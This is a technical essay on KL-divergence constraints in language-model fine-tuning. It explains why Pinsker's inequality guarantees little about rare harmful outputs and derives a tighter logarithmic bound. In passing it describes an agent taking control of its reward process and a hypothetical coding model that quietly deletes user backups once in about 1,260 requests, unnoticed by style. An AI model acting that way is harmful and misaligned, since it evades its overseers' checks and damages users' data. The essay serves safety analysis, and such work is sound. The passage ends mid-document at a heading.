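# Why Pinsker's inequality says almost nothing about rare harmful events under a KL constraint

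## What a KL budget is asked to guarantee about a rare event

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When developers train a language model further, they keep the KL divergence between the new version and an earlier, trusted one small, hoping that whatever the trusted version almost never did will stay rare. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a limit on KL into a limit on how much the probability of any single event can change. This is useful for common events but guarantees almost nothing about very rare ones, which leaves open what else the same KL limit can guarantee.

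Suppose a trusted model, the reference model, produces a certain harmful output once in a billion uses. Its developers train it further and hold the KL divergence between the updated model and the reference model to 0.01 nats (defined below). Testing can hardly settle how likely the harmful output is now, because a tester would have to draw about three billion outputs and find nothing harmful among them to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is still no higher than one in a billion. Any answer before the model goes into use therefore has to come from the two numbers the developers already have, the original rate of one in a billion and the KL limit of 0.01 nats.

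### Why developers anchor a model to a reference

The practice is most familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's mistakes. An anchor keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model was reliable. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, it also penalises the model for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model, and a rare harmful output is one such response.

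Developers also anchor because later fine-tuning can weaken safety training. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 300 harmful examples, and the success rate of attacks rose from below 9 per cent to about 97 per cent. Even harmless training data made the models somewhat less safe. When the researchers added a KL penalty that tightened whenever a risk estimator flagged the training data, attacks on the five models succeeded between about 2 and 9 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that an anchor helps against common harms. It is weak evidence about one-in-a-billion events, because error margins of up to about a percentage point would hide a rise from one in a billion to one in a thousand.

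Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, make the claim for rare events outright. If the updated model gives real weight to an action that the reference model almost never takes, they argue, the KL divergence is high, so for very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference model the method "ensures they remain very unlikely". The argument points the right way, but "very unlikely" is not a number. Over a billion uses, one in a billion means a single expected incident and one in a thousand means a million of them. (Their own worry lies elsewhere, with reference models that merely imitate trusted people and therefore give some probability to things those people would never do. That is a worry about the starting probability, before any KL budget comes in.)

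### A penalty or a cap

The usual way to impose the anchor is a penalty in the training objective. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(updated model ‖ reference model),

where the developers choose β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one leaves the optimiser freer to chase reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. The same book speaks of spending a "KL budget", though β is really a price. Nothing stops the model from running up a large KL divergence if the reward covers the cost. Cohen and colleagues met this problem in their own experiments: once their agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward swamped the fixed penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent that kept the agent from learning at all. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) treats β as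 a dial for the KL divergence that results, and compares only settings in which that divergence stays below a threshold.

The alternative to a fixed penalty is a hard cap on KL. Cohen and colleagues switched to one, building a model whose architecture cannot exceed a KL budget they set at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) enforces a cap while the model is writing, to reduce copyright risk. It sets a total budget for the output, records how much each token (a word or piece of a word) uses, and carries any remainder over to later tokens, with a proof that the total stays within the budget. For models that keep learning after release, *STABLE* (2025) uses a gate to check every update. The gate can measure KL or one of two other quantities, and it either shrinks an update that exceeds the budget until it fits or rejects it.

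A cap and a penalty are equivalent for the question about the rare event, because both give a KL budget ε. A cap fixes ε in advance. With a penalty, the developers can measure the KL divergence after training and treat it as ε. Here ε is 0.01.

### The quantities, with numbers

An event A is a set of outputs, here the harmful ones. For a coding model, A might be every program that quietly deletes the user's backups. The reference model's output falls in A with probability p, and the updated model's with probability q. In the running example, p is 10⁻⁹ and q is unknown. A tiny but positive p is normal for language models. They usually give every token in their vocabulary some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence*, "astronomically small".

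The KL divergence of the updated model from the reference model is

D(new‖ref) = Σ new(y) ln( new(y) / ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y, and new(y) and ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to y. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the outputs of the updated model. Take a case with only two outcomes, A and not A, in which the reference model gives A a probability of 1 per cent and the updated model gives it 10 per cent. Then

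D(new‖ref) = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144.

The other direction, D(ref‖new), averages over the reference model's outputs and comes out differently:

D(ref‖new) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071.

Authors call these directions "forward" and "reverse" KL, and do not always agree on which is which, so it is safer to write them out. RLHF penalises D(new‖ref), and ε limits that direction throughout, counted over whole outputs. (The direction, the length of the output and the averaging over prompts all affect what a reported KL figure is worth, a matter for the section on what the measured figure covers.)

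The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) defines it as infinite if the updated model can produce something to which the reference model gives probability zero. Any finite budget therefore guarantees that the updated model cannot produce anything the reference model cannot. Cohen and colleagues count this guarantee as a reason to prefer KL to other measures of distance, but it does not help when p is one in a billion.

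The results above are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and 0.144 nats is 0.208 bits. A published KL figure needs to be in the same unit as the formula it is used in. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), for example, works in bits, so its version of Pinsker's inequality has an extra factor of ln 2.

Cohen and colleagues suggest reading KL in terms of an observer who sees an output from the updated model and has to judge whether that model or the reference model wrote it. D(new‖ref) is the evidence for the right answer that the observer can expect to gain from the output. At 0.01 nats, one output multiplies the observer's odds in favor of the updated model by about 1.01 on (geometric) average. An observer who sees only a handful of outputs will find it nearly impossible to tell the two models apart, so such a budget can easily seem safe.

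Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Equivalently, it is half the sum of the absolute differences over all outputs. In the two-outcome case, it is ½(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09, the gap between 10 per cent and 1 per cent. This gap does not depend on the starting probability, so a total variation distance of 0.01 would allow an event's probability to rise from 50 to 51 per cent or from one in a billion to one in a hundred.

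### Why only two numbers matter

The budget applies to a language model's whole distribution over outputs, but the question about A involves only p and q because the KL divergence splits into parts. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring safety in reasoning models, gives the split in an appendix for one particular set of outputs, and the same algebra works for any set.

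Take an output y inside A. The updated model's probability of y is q times the probability of y given that the output is in A, which we can write new(y|A). In the same way ref(y) = p × ref(y|A). The logarithm of the ratio therefore breaks in two:

ln( new(y)/ref(y) ) = ln(q/p) + ln( new(y|A)/ref(y|A) ).

Averaging over the outputs in A gives q ln(q/p), plus q times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions within A. Outputs outside A behave the same way, with 1−q and 1−p in place of q and p. Altogether

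D(new‖ref) = d(q‖p) + q × (KL within A) + (1−q) × (KL outside A),

where

d(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

The function d(q‖p) is the two-outcome divergence, the quantity worked out above for 10 and 1 per cent. The remaining terms are KL divergences with non-negative weights, so they cannot be negative. Dropping them leaves d(q‖p) ≤ D(new‖ref), and hence

d(q‖p) ≤ ε.

To illustrate the split, suppose the reference model has two harmless outputs with probability 0.495 each and two harmful ones with probability 0.005 each. The updated model gives the harmless outputs probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, and the harmful ones 0.08 and 0.02. The full KL divergence is 0.215 nats. Of this, 0.144 comes from the rise in the total probability of harm from p = 0.01 to q = 0.10, while 0.019 comes from the changed balance between the two harmful outputs and 0.051 from the changed balance between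 the harmless ones (the parts sum to 0.214 because of rounding). An observer who could see only whether each output was harmful would measure only the 0.144.

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues state in general form. Transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, and sorting outputs into "A" and "not A" is one such transformation. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also extend the inequality from events to scores between 0 and 1, so a developer who grades outputs by severity on that scale can let p and q be the two models' average grades.

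The inequality can hold with equality. If the updated model scales the probability of every harmful output by one common factor and every harmless output by another, the relative probabilities within each group don't change, so the two extra terms vanish and the KL divergence equals d(q‖p) exactly. Any q that satisfies d(q‖p) ≤ ε is therefore the harm probability of some distribution within the budget.

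### How large can q be?

In the running example, raising the probability of the harmful output a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, uses d(10⁻⁶‖10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.0000059 nats, about 1/1,700 of the budget. Raising it to one in a thousand would take 0.0128 nats, which exceeds the budget. Since d(q‖p) increases as q rises above p, the largest possible q lies between these two values, and we will use the logarithmic bound to locate it.

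That largest q depends on which distributions fit within the budget, and the upper bound from an inequality may be far higher. For ε = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of about 7 per cent, but no model within the budget comes near it. A model with q = 0.07 would need a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats, 120 times the budget.

People call such a bound vacuous in two senses. Strictly, a bound on a probability is vacuous when it exceeds 1, since every probability satisfies it. With the 10-nat budget of Cohen and colleagues, Pinsker's inequality permits a q of 2.2. More loosely, a bound is vacuous when it is below 1 but still far above anything tolerable. A bound of 7 per cent allows 70 million harmful outputs in a billion uses, which is no help to a developer who needs to rule out a thousand. Lee and colleagues give a similar caution about their own bounds, which remain valid when the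 fitted model is far from its target but "may then be uninformative".

The updated model reaches the largest q only if it uses its whole KL budget to make A more probable. RLHF uses the budget for whatever increases reward, and harmful outputs may earn none, so training may well push q below p. The budget even allows the model to remove the harmful output altogether, which would use about a billionth of a nat.

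## The additive bounds of Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

Two standard inequalities turn the KL budget ε into a limit on q. Pinsker's inequality is

|q − p| ≤ √(ε/2),

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

|q − p| ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε)).

Both bounds are additive, meaning that they limit the gap between q and p to a number of percentage points that depends only on ε. With ε = 0.01, Pinsker's inequality permits a gap of 7.1 points and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound permits 10. Pinsker's inequality is therefore useful for a harmful output that the reference model produces 30 per cent of the time, because it caps the new rate at about 37 per cent. For an output that the reference model produces once in a billion uses, the same 7.1-point gap allows a rate of about 7.1 per cent.

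### Why an additive bound is attractive

Neither formula has p on its right-hand side, so a developer can calculate the permitted gap without knowing p. For rare harms, nobody knows p. The running example assumes a value for it, and testing helps as little with the reference model as with the updated one. Any bound that takes p as an input is therefore uncertain too.

The bounds also hold for every event at once, because they limit the total variation distance, which is the largest gap in probability over all events. One KL figure therefore covers both the harms on the developers' list and the harms that nobody has thought of. If the developers sort harmful outputs into twelve categories, the probability of any one category can rise by at most 7.1 points. The same limit applies to the combined probability of all twelve, because "an output in any of the twelve" is itself an event.

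The developers also don't have to agree on what counts as harmful. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. One AI judge labelled 12.3 per cent of the answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own judge found that 28.2 per cent fulfilled the request. Whichever judge is right, a KL budget of 0.01 nats on those requests keeps both rates within 7.1 percentage points of their starting values.

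Total variation distance is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality holds whether the budget limits D(new‖ref) or D(ref‖new). A reader can therefore apply it to a paper that reports "the KL" without giving a direction.

These advantages reflect how statisticians wanted to use the inequalities. Mark Pinsker proved his inequality with a worse constant, and Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the present constant in the late 1960s. Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published theirs in 1978, in work on how accurately any method can estimate a probability density from data. Such work often involves showing that two possible sources of the data are hard to tell apart.

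Suppose an observer sees n independent outputs from one of the two models, each equally likely to be the source, and has to judge which model wrote them. The KL divergence for n outputs is n times that for one. The observer guesses right with probability at most ½(1 + total variation distance), so after a single output at 0.01 nats the chance of success is at most 53.5 per cent. To be right 95 per cent of the time, the observer needs a total variation distance of 0.9, which by Bretagnolle–Huber takes at least 167 outputs. An event that even the updated model seldom produces, such as the sabotage a developer worries about, will probably not turn up among 167 outputs, so it makes little difference to the observer.

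### What safety papers prove with it

Lee and colleagues' *THINKSAFE* contains the most careful use. Their method fine-tunes a reasoning model on its own responses after a safety classifier has removed the unsafe ones. On benign prompts, the training target is the original model's distribution restricted to the responses that the classifier accepts. Write α for the share it accepts and δ for the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the target, averaged over the target's outputs. Lee and colleagues prove that the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, changes by at most

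(1 − α) + √(δ/2).

The first term is the exact total variation distance that filtering creates, and the second is Pinsker's inequality applied to the imperfect fit. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier rejected 0.63 per cent of responses to benign prompts. If δ were 0.01, accuracy on these prompts could change by at most about 7.7 points.

That theorem protects usefulness. For unsafe responses Lee and colleagues do not use Pinsker's inequality at all. The target never contains a rejected response, so if the fine-tuned model produces one with probability q, the divergence δ must be at least −ln(1 − q). Rearranged, this gives

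q ≤ 1 − e^(−δ),

or 1.0 per cent at δ = 0.01, where Pinsker's inequality would give 7.1. The paper that proves Pinsker's inequality in full thus gets a better limit on harm by going back to the divergence itself.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that neither theorem shows that δ is small after training on a finite set of examples. In their results, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B still gave harmful responses to 9.6 per cent of the prompts in HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, according to the same classifier that had filtered the training data. By the second theorem, δ therefore averaged at least 0.10 nats over the HarmBench prompts, ten times the budget in the running example.

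Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, apply Pinsker's inequality inside the model. They study models that improve by training on problems they generate themselves, and they locate a "safety circuit", the 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of internal features that contribute most to refusals. During training they penalise the KL divergence between the circuit's activations before and after. Their Theorem 12 states that if this divergence is at most ε, the average probability of refusing a harmful request changes by at most C√ε, where

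C = L √|S| B / √2.

Here |S| is the number of features in the circuit, B is the largest activation, and L measures how sharply the refusal probability responds to the activations.

The theorem gives no usable number until someone estimates C, which may be large. With 10,000 features and both other constants equal to 1, C is about 71, so a guarantee of 5 points would require a divergence below 0.0000005 nats. The proof also has a gap. It uses the total variation distance between the overall distributions of activations to infer how much the activations change on each prompt, but two prompts could swap activations without changing the overall distribution.

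The gap is easy to close. If the refusal probability really is a fixed function of the circuit's activations, as the proof assumes, the definition of total variation distance limits the change in its average to √(ε/2), with no further constant. The assumption is the weak point. When Liu and colleagues set the circuit's activations to zero in a Llama model, refusals fell from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, which suggests that a good part of refusal lies outside the circuit. (Their KL also puts the reference model first, and it covers activations rather than outputs.)

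The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. On 520 harmful requests not used to find the circuit, refusal rates started at 96 to 99 per cent and fell to roughly 70 to 75 per cent after 500 steps of training without the anchor. With the anchor, they stayed above 95 per cent.

Latif and colleagues anchor the model's weights instead of its outputs. An appendix analyses when limiting how far the weights move also limits the change in the unsafe rate, which is the share of responses that a judge labels unsafe. A KL limit would be enough, because if the divergence is at most κ nats on the test prompts, the unsafe rate changes by at most √(κ/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

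*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) also states a limit on attack success that includes a KL term. The divergence compares a model whose safety-related neurons have been switched off with the same model intact, so it concerns an attacker who tampers with a finished model, not drift during further training.

### Where the proof loses the rarity

The proof that Lee and colleagues give starts from the two-outcome divergence d(q‖p), which the KL budget limits directly. Fix p and let q vary. At q = p the divergence is zero, and so is its slope, which is

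ln(q/p) − ln( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is at any point u

1/u + 1/(1−u) = 1/( u(1−u) ).

Adding up the curvature from p to q gives the slope at q, and adding up the slopes gives the divergence. For q above p, the two steps combine into

d(q‖p) = ∫ (q−u) / ( u(1−u) ) du, with u running from p to q.

So far the calculation is exact. The product u(1−u) is never larger than 1/4, so the curvature is never smaller than 4, a minimum it reaches at u = 1/2. The proof now puts 4 in place of the curvature everywhere. The integral becomes 2(q−p)², which gives

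2(q−p)² ≤ d(q‖p) ≤ ε,

and solving for the gap gives Pinsker's inequality. The case of q below p works the same way.

The starting point p drops out of the bound when the proof replaces the true curvature with 4. Near u = 1/2 this changes almost nothing. But the true curvature is about 15 at u = 0.07, about 1,000 at one in a thousand, and about a billion at one in a billion. As an event's probability rises from one in a billion, it passes through this whole range of high curvature, but the proof counts the KL as if the curvature were 4 throughout.

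How much this matters depends on how far the event's probability rises. Pinsker's inequality understates the KL divergence required for a rise from one in a billion to one in a million by a factor of about three million. For a rise from one in a billion to 7 per cent, the factor is only about 120, because most of that range lies where the curvature is moderate.

At small budgets, Pinsker's inequality is nearly the best possible bound that does not depend on p. Such a bound has to hold for every p, including p = 1/2, where a budget of 0.01 nats permits a rise of 7.06 percentage points and Pinsker's inequality gives 7.07. Improving on it for rare events therefore requires a bound that depends on p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and the same budget, the true maximum of q is 0.079 per cent, about a ninetieth of what Pinsker's inequality allows.

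### What Bretagnolle–Huber adds

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality addresses a different weakness of Pinsker's bound, which grows without limit as ε grows and becomes strictly vacuous above 2 nats, where it exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1.

| KL budget ε (nats) | Pinsker: largest change | Bretagnolle–Huber: largest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.71% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 10% |
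| 0.1 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 | 71% | 80% |
| 10 | above 100% | 99.998% |

Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter than Pinsker's inequality only above about 1.59 nats, and at that budget both already permit a change of 89 percentage points. For small budgets it is looser by a factor of about 1.4. At 10 nats, Cohen and colleagues' smaller budget, it rules out only changes of more than 99.998 points. A statistician can use that figure to show that the observer's guess is still not quite certain, but a developer learns nothing from it about a harmful output.

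The proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound discards the rarity of A at a different step. It uses the overlap between two distributions, which is the sum of √(new × ref) over all outcomes. The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no outcome in common. For the two outcomes A and not A, the proof first shows that overlap² is at least e^(−ε), and then that |q − p| is at most √(1 − overlap²).

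When p is tiny, the squared overlap is almost exactly 1 − q. To within a negligible error, the first step alone then gives q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε), which is 1.0 per cent at ε = 0.01. The second step takes a square root, which loosens the bound to 10 per cent. A developer concerned with rare events can stop after the first step and get a bound ten times tighter. But this bound is also a fixed allowance that stays at 1.0 per cent as p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, where it is about thirteen times the true maximum.

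### How small a budget would have to be

A developer can also read Pinsker's inequality backwards, starting from the largest acceptable q and asking what budget would guarantee it. Suppose the requirement is that the event should at most double in probability. The permitted gap is then p itself, and Pinsker's inequality certifies the requirement only if

ε ≤ 2p².

For an event with probability one in a billion, the KL budget is 2×10⁻¹⁸ nats. The two models' probabilities for a typical output would then have to agree to about two parts in a billion. Latif and colleagues trained their models in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so in practice the budget rules out further training.

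The event does not become that much likelier that cheaply, though. The KL divergence that doubling really requires is d(2p‖p), and the two quantities move apart as the event gets rarer:

| Probability p under the reference model | Budget at which Pinsker certifies "at most doubled" (nats) | KL that doubling really takes (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.044 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0039 | 20 |
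| 0.1% | 2×10⁻⁶ | 0.00039 | 190 |
| one in a billion | 2×10⁻¹⁸ | 3.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 190 million |

The KL budget that Pinsker's inequality requires to rule out a doubling falls with the square of p, while the KL divergence actually needed to double p falls only in proportion to p. When p is 10 per cent, a developer who relies on Pinsker's inequality gives up about half of the usable budget. Whether a simpler bound justifies that loss is a matter of taste, but when p is 0.1 per cent the loss is hard to justify.

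However, even the true KL divergence needed to double the probability of a one-in-a-billion event is small. A budget of 0.01 nats is about 26 million times that amount, so no correct analysis could guarantee that the probability at most doubles under that budget.

### Where the additive bound is enough

Defenders of the additive bound can reply that most safety work does not deal with one-in-a-billion events. Latif and colleagues audited nine models on two benchmarks, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.5 per cent for the safest commercial model to 58.2 per cent for a small reasoning model. Researchers argue about differences of a few percentage points. In the same study, switching on the "thinking" mode of four Qwen3 models raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points. A bound of 7.1 points is informative on that scale, and a bound of 0.71 points, from a budget of 0.0001 nats, is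 smaller than most benchmarks can measure.

Latif and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts from VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning, and an AI judge labelled 15.4 per cent of the responses unsafe. Suppose a developer trains this model further, with the present version as the reference model, and keeps D(new‖ref) at or below 0.01 nats on prompts like these. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the new unsafe rate lies between 8.3 and 22.5 per cent. Solving d(q‖p) = 0.01 exactly gives 10.5 to 20.7 per cent. Pinsker's upper limit is less than two points too high, and the developer can calculate it by hand.

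The limit also applies to improvements. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B to refuse harmful requests and reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9 per cent (the judge was the same AI model that had supplied the training reward, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation). That rate lies outside the exact range. Reaching it takes at least 0.013 nats on those prompts, so a cap of 0.01 would have prevented this improvement. Anchoring to a reference model that is unsafe 15 per cent of the time preserves much of the unsafety, which is a reason to repair the reference model first.

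The additive bound can be useful even where the starting rate is low, if the feared outcome is a large change. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 99.0 per cent of harmful requests before its self-training and 69.9 per cent afterwards. By Pinsker's inequality, a fall of 29 points needs a KL divergence of at least 0.17 nats on those requests, and the exact minimum for D(new‖ref) is 0.80. A budget of 0.01 nats would have kept the refusal rate above 92 per cent, without anyone having to find a safety circuit first. The guarantee holds only for the prompts that the budget covers. This is a serious limitation when a model trains with a safety instruction in its prompt and then runs without one, as in the study by Latif and colleagues. The guarantee also doesn't show that the model could still have learned its mathematics within so small a budget.

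A rare kind of harmful output can become far more common while barely changing the overall benchmark rate, which the bound controls well. Suppose one kind of harmful output has a probability of one in a billion under VibeThinker-3B, and further training uses the whole KL budget to raise it to the true maximum of 0.079 per cent. The overall unsafe rate then rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,600 responses, the size Latif and colleagues used, would contain one or two examples of the new behaviour among roughly 250 unsafe responses of the usual kinds.

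## The logarithmic bound: KL divided by the log of the event's rarity

Additive bounds do not depend on how rare an event is, but KL divergence does, because it contains the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one. Cohen and colleagues rely on that logarithm when they recommend KL as the safer constraint, though they do not derive a bound from it. A bound that keeps the logarithm is far tighter for rare events than any additive one, and it shows the most protection a KL constraint can give.

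### What a total variation limit would permit

Unlike a finite KL budget, a limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee that impossible events stay impossible. Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows how badly such a limit can fail.

The theorem concerns an agent that maximises a utility function (a score for each possible history of actions and observations) while its total variation distance from the reference model stays below a limit. Any action this agent takes more often than the reference model does is optimal under the utility function. The proof is an exchange argument. If the agent had raised the probability of a suboptimal action, it could move a small amount of that probability to an optimal one. The distance from the reference model would not grow, because the agent already takes the suboptimal action more often than the reference model does. Expected utility would rise,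 so the agent could not have been at its maximum.

This is a problem when the optimal behaviour is harmful, for instance if an agent can get a perfect score by taking control of the process that rewards it. The agent then puts all the probability it is allowed to add on such actions. With a limit of 0.07, it could take the harmful action 7 per cent of the time even though its reference model never would. Real training does not optimise this perfectly, but a guarantee should hold even for an agent that does.

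For an event with a tiny positive probability, the comparison with KL needs a number.

### Deriving the bound

The number comes from a formula named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each output. Then

average of f under the updated model ≤ D(new‖ref) + ln( average of e^f under the reference model ).

To prove it, build a third distribution by multiplying each reference probability by e^f and rescaling so that the total is 1:

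tilt(y) = ref(y) e^(f(y)) / Z, where Z is the average of e^f under the reference model.

Writing out the KL divergence of the updated model from this tilted distribution gives

D(new‖tilt) = D(new‖ref) − (average of f under the updated model) + ln Z.

The left-hand side is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. Moving the average of f to the other side gives the formula.

For a rare event, let f equal some positive number t on every output in A and 0 on all the others. The average of f under the updated model is then tq. Under the reference model, e^f equals e^t with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its average is 1 − p + pe^t. Dividing by t gives

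q ≤ ( ε + ln(1 − p + pe^t) ) / t, for every t above 0.

Each value of t gives a valid bound, so the user can choose the t that gives the lowest one. In the running example, the bound is 1 per cent at t = 1, 0.2 per cent at t = 5 and 0.1 per cent at t = 10. Beyond about t = 14 it gets worse, reaching 2 per cent at t = 20 and 31 per cent at t = 30. The bound is loose for small t because the budget ε is divided by too small a number, and for large t because the factor e^t outweighs even a p of one in a billion, so the second term dominates.

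Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, derive the same family another way. They want to limit the chance that a learning algorithm does much worse on new data than on its training data, and they start from the data-processing inequality. They also show why no cleverer f would help. Among all functions that take one value on A and another value everywhere else, the best choice gives back exactly the two-outcome divergence d(q‖p). In their comparison with earlier work, they improve on the best known inequalities for several other divergences, but for KL they only match what was already there. (Both they and Gerchinovitz and colleagues use p for the new probability and q for the reference one, the reverse of the letters here.)

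### Three choices of t

The easiest choice is t = ln(1/p), which is 20.7 for an event of one in a billion. Then pe^t = 1, the second term is at most ln 2, and

q ≤ (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues reach this simple form by a different route, which makes its weakness easy to see. Multiplying out d(q‖p) and rearranging gives

q ln(1/p) = d(q‖p) + H(q) + (1−q) ln(1−p),

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin that lands on "harmful" with probability q. The last term is never positive, so it can go. The entropy is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin, and putting ln 2 in its place gives the simple form. But a coin that lands on "harmful" once in a thousand throws is nowhere near fair. At the largest q that a budget of 0.01 nats permits, the entropy is about 0.0065, and the simple form replaces it with 0.69. Even with a budget of zero, when the two models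 are identical, the simple form still allows 3.3 per cent. Below about 0.0023 nats it is weaker than Pinsker's inequality.

The same paper gives a short proof of a refined Pinsker inequality that Ordentlich and Weinberger published in 2005. For p below about 13 per cent, the inequality limits the gap between q and p to √(ε/ln(1/p)). At 0.01 nats this gives 2.2 per cent, which is tighter than both the simple form and the ordinary Pinsker bound but still far above the true maximum because of the square root.

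A better choice for small budgets is t = ln(ε/p), which requires ε to be larger than p. Then pe^t = ε, the second term is at most ε, and

q ≤ 2ε / ln(ε/p).

For the running example, the logarithm is 16.1, so the bound is 0.02/16.1, or 0.12 per cent. A developer can compute this tuned form on a pocket calculator.

The best t is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A rise, ln( q(1−p) / (p(1−q)) ). The bound then equals the exact maximum, which is the q above p at which d(q‖p) = ε. This q has no closed-form formula, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. For ε = 0.01 nats, the best t is 13.6 and the maximum is 0.079 per cent.

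A lemma from robust reinforcement learning confirms that the bound is tight at the best t. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian et al., 2026) studies agents that must perform well even if the real environment differs from the simulator by up to a given KL divergence. This requires computing the worst average outcome over all environments within that limit. The lemma, taken from earlier work, states that this worst case equals the best value of an exponential formula with one free parameter. If the outcome is whether A happens, that formula is the family above, with 1/t as the parameter.

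For p = 10⁻⁹ the forms compare as follows:

| KL budget ε (nats) | Exact maximum of q | Tuned form 2ε/ln(ε/p) | Simple form (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | Bare ratio ε/ln(1/p), not a bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0012% | 0.0017% | 3.3% | 0.00048% |
| 0.01 | 0.079% | 0.12% | 3.4% | 0.048% |
| 0.1 | 0.68% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.48% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 87% | 51.6% | 48% |

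The tuned form is better for budgets well below 1 nat, and the simple form is better for budgets above 1 nat. Both bounds hold throughout the table. The exact maximum falls almost in proportion to the budget. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the maximum by a factor of 67, but lowers Pinsker's bound only by a factor of 10.

The bare ratio in the last column is too low to be a valid bound, although people often quote it as the logarithmic bound. It leaves out the entropy in the equation above, and the entropy is positive. At 0.01 nats the ratio is 0.048 per cent, but a model within the budget can reach 0.079 per cent.

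### The model that reaches the maximum

The tilted distribution from the proof, with the best t, attains the exact maximum. It differs from the reference model only in moving probability onto A. In the running example, it multiplies the probability of every harmful output by about 795,000 and that of every harmless output by 0.9992.

For the coding model whose rare harm is a program that quietly deletes the user's backups, the worst-case version writes the same ordinary programs as the reference model, in the same proportions. About once in 1,260 requests, it writes a destructive program instead. It draws that program from the same distribution as the reference model's own rare destructive programs, so the style doesn't give it away.

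Such a large change fits within such a small KL budget because D(new‖ref) averages over the updated model's own outputs. When the model writes a destructive program, the logarithm of the probability ratio is 13.6, but this happens in only 0.079 per cent of uses, so it adds 0.0108 nats to the average. The harmless outputs, each slightly less likely than before, subtract 0.0008 nats, which brings the total to 0.0100.

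For an observer guessing which model wrote an output, the average factor of about 1.01 on the odds combines two very different cases. In 1,259 of 1,260 uses, the output is harmless and the observer learns almost nothing. In the remaining one, the output is a destructive program and the odds jump by a factor of 795,000. Anyone who recognises that program as destructive has very strong evidence that the model has changed, but only after the model has produced it.

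With a larger budget the model can switch more often, and with a large enough budget it can switch every time. *Upper tails for arithmetic progressions revisited* (2024), a combinatorics paper, shows that the least KL divergence that makes an event certain is −ln p, achieved by conditioning the reference distribution on the event. Mathematicians use this fact to show that a rare event is not too improbable. They construct a distribution under which the event always happens and calculate its KL divergence from the original. For an event of one in a billion, −ln p is 20.7 nats. Wang and colleagues find the same threshold in their problem, where once the budget reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest transition probability, the agent has to plan for the worst path through the environment, however improbable its steps were in the simulator.

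Cohen and colleagues set budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, both close to this threshold. If the reference model does something in one conversation in a billion, a budget of 10 nats allows a probability of up to 51.6 per cent, and 20 nats allows up to 97 per cent.

### How slowly the maximum falls with rarity

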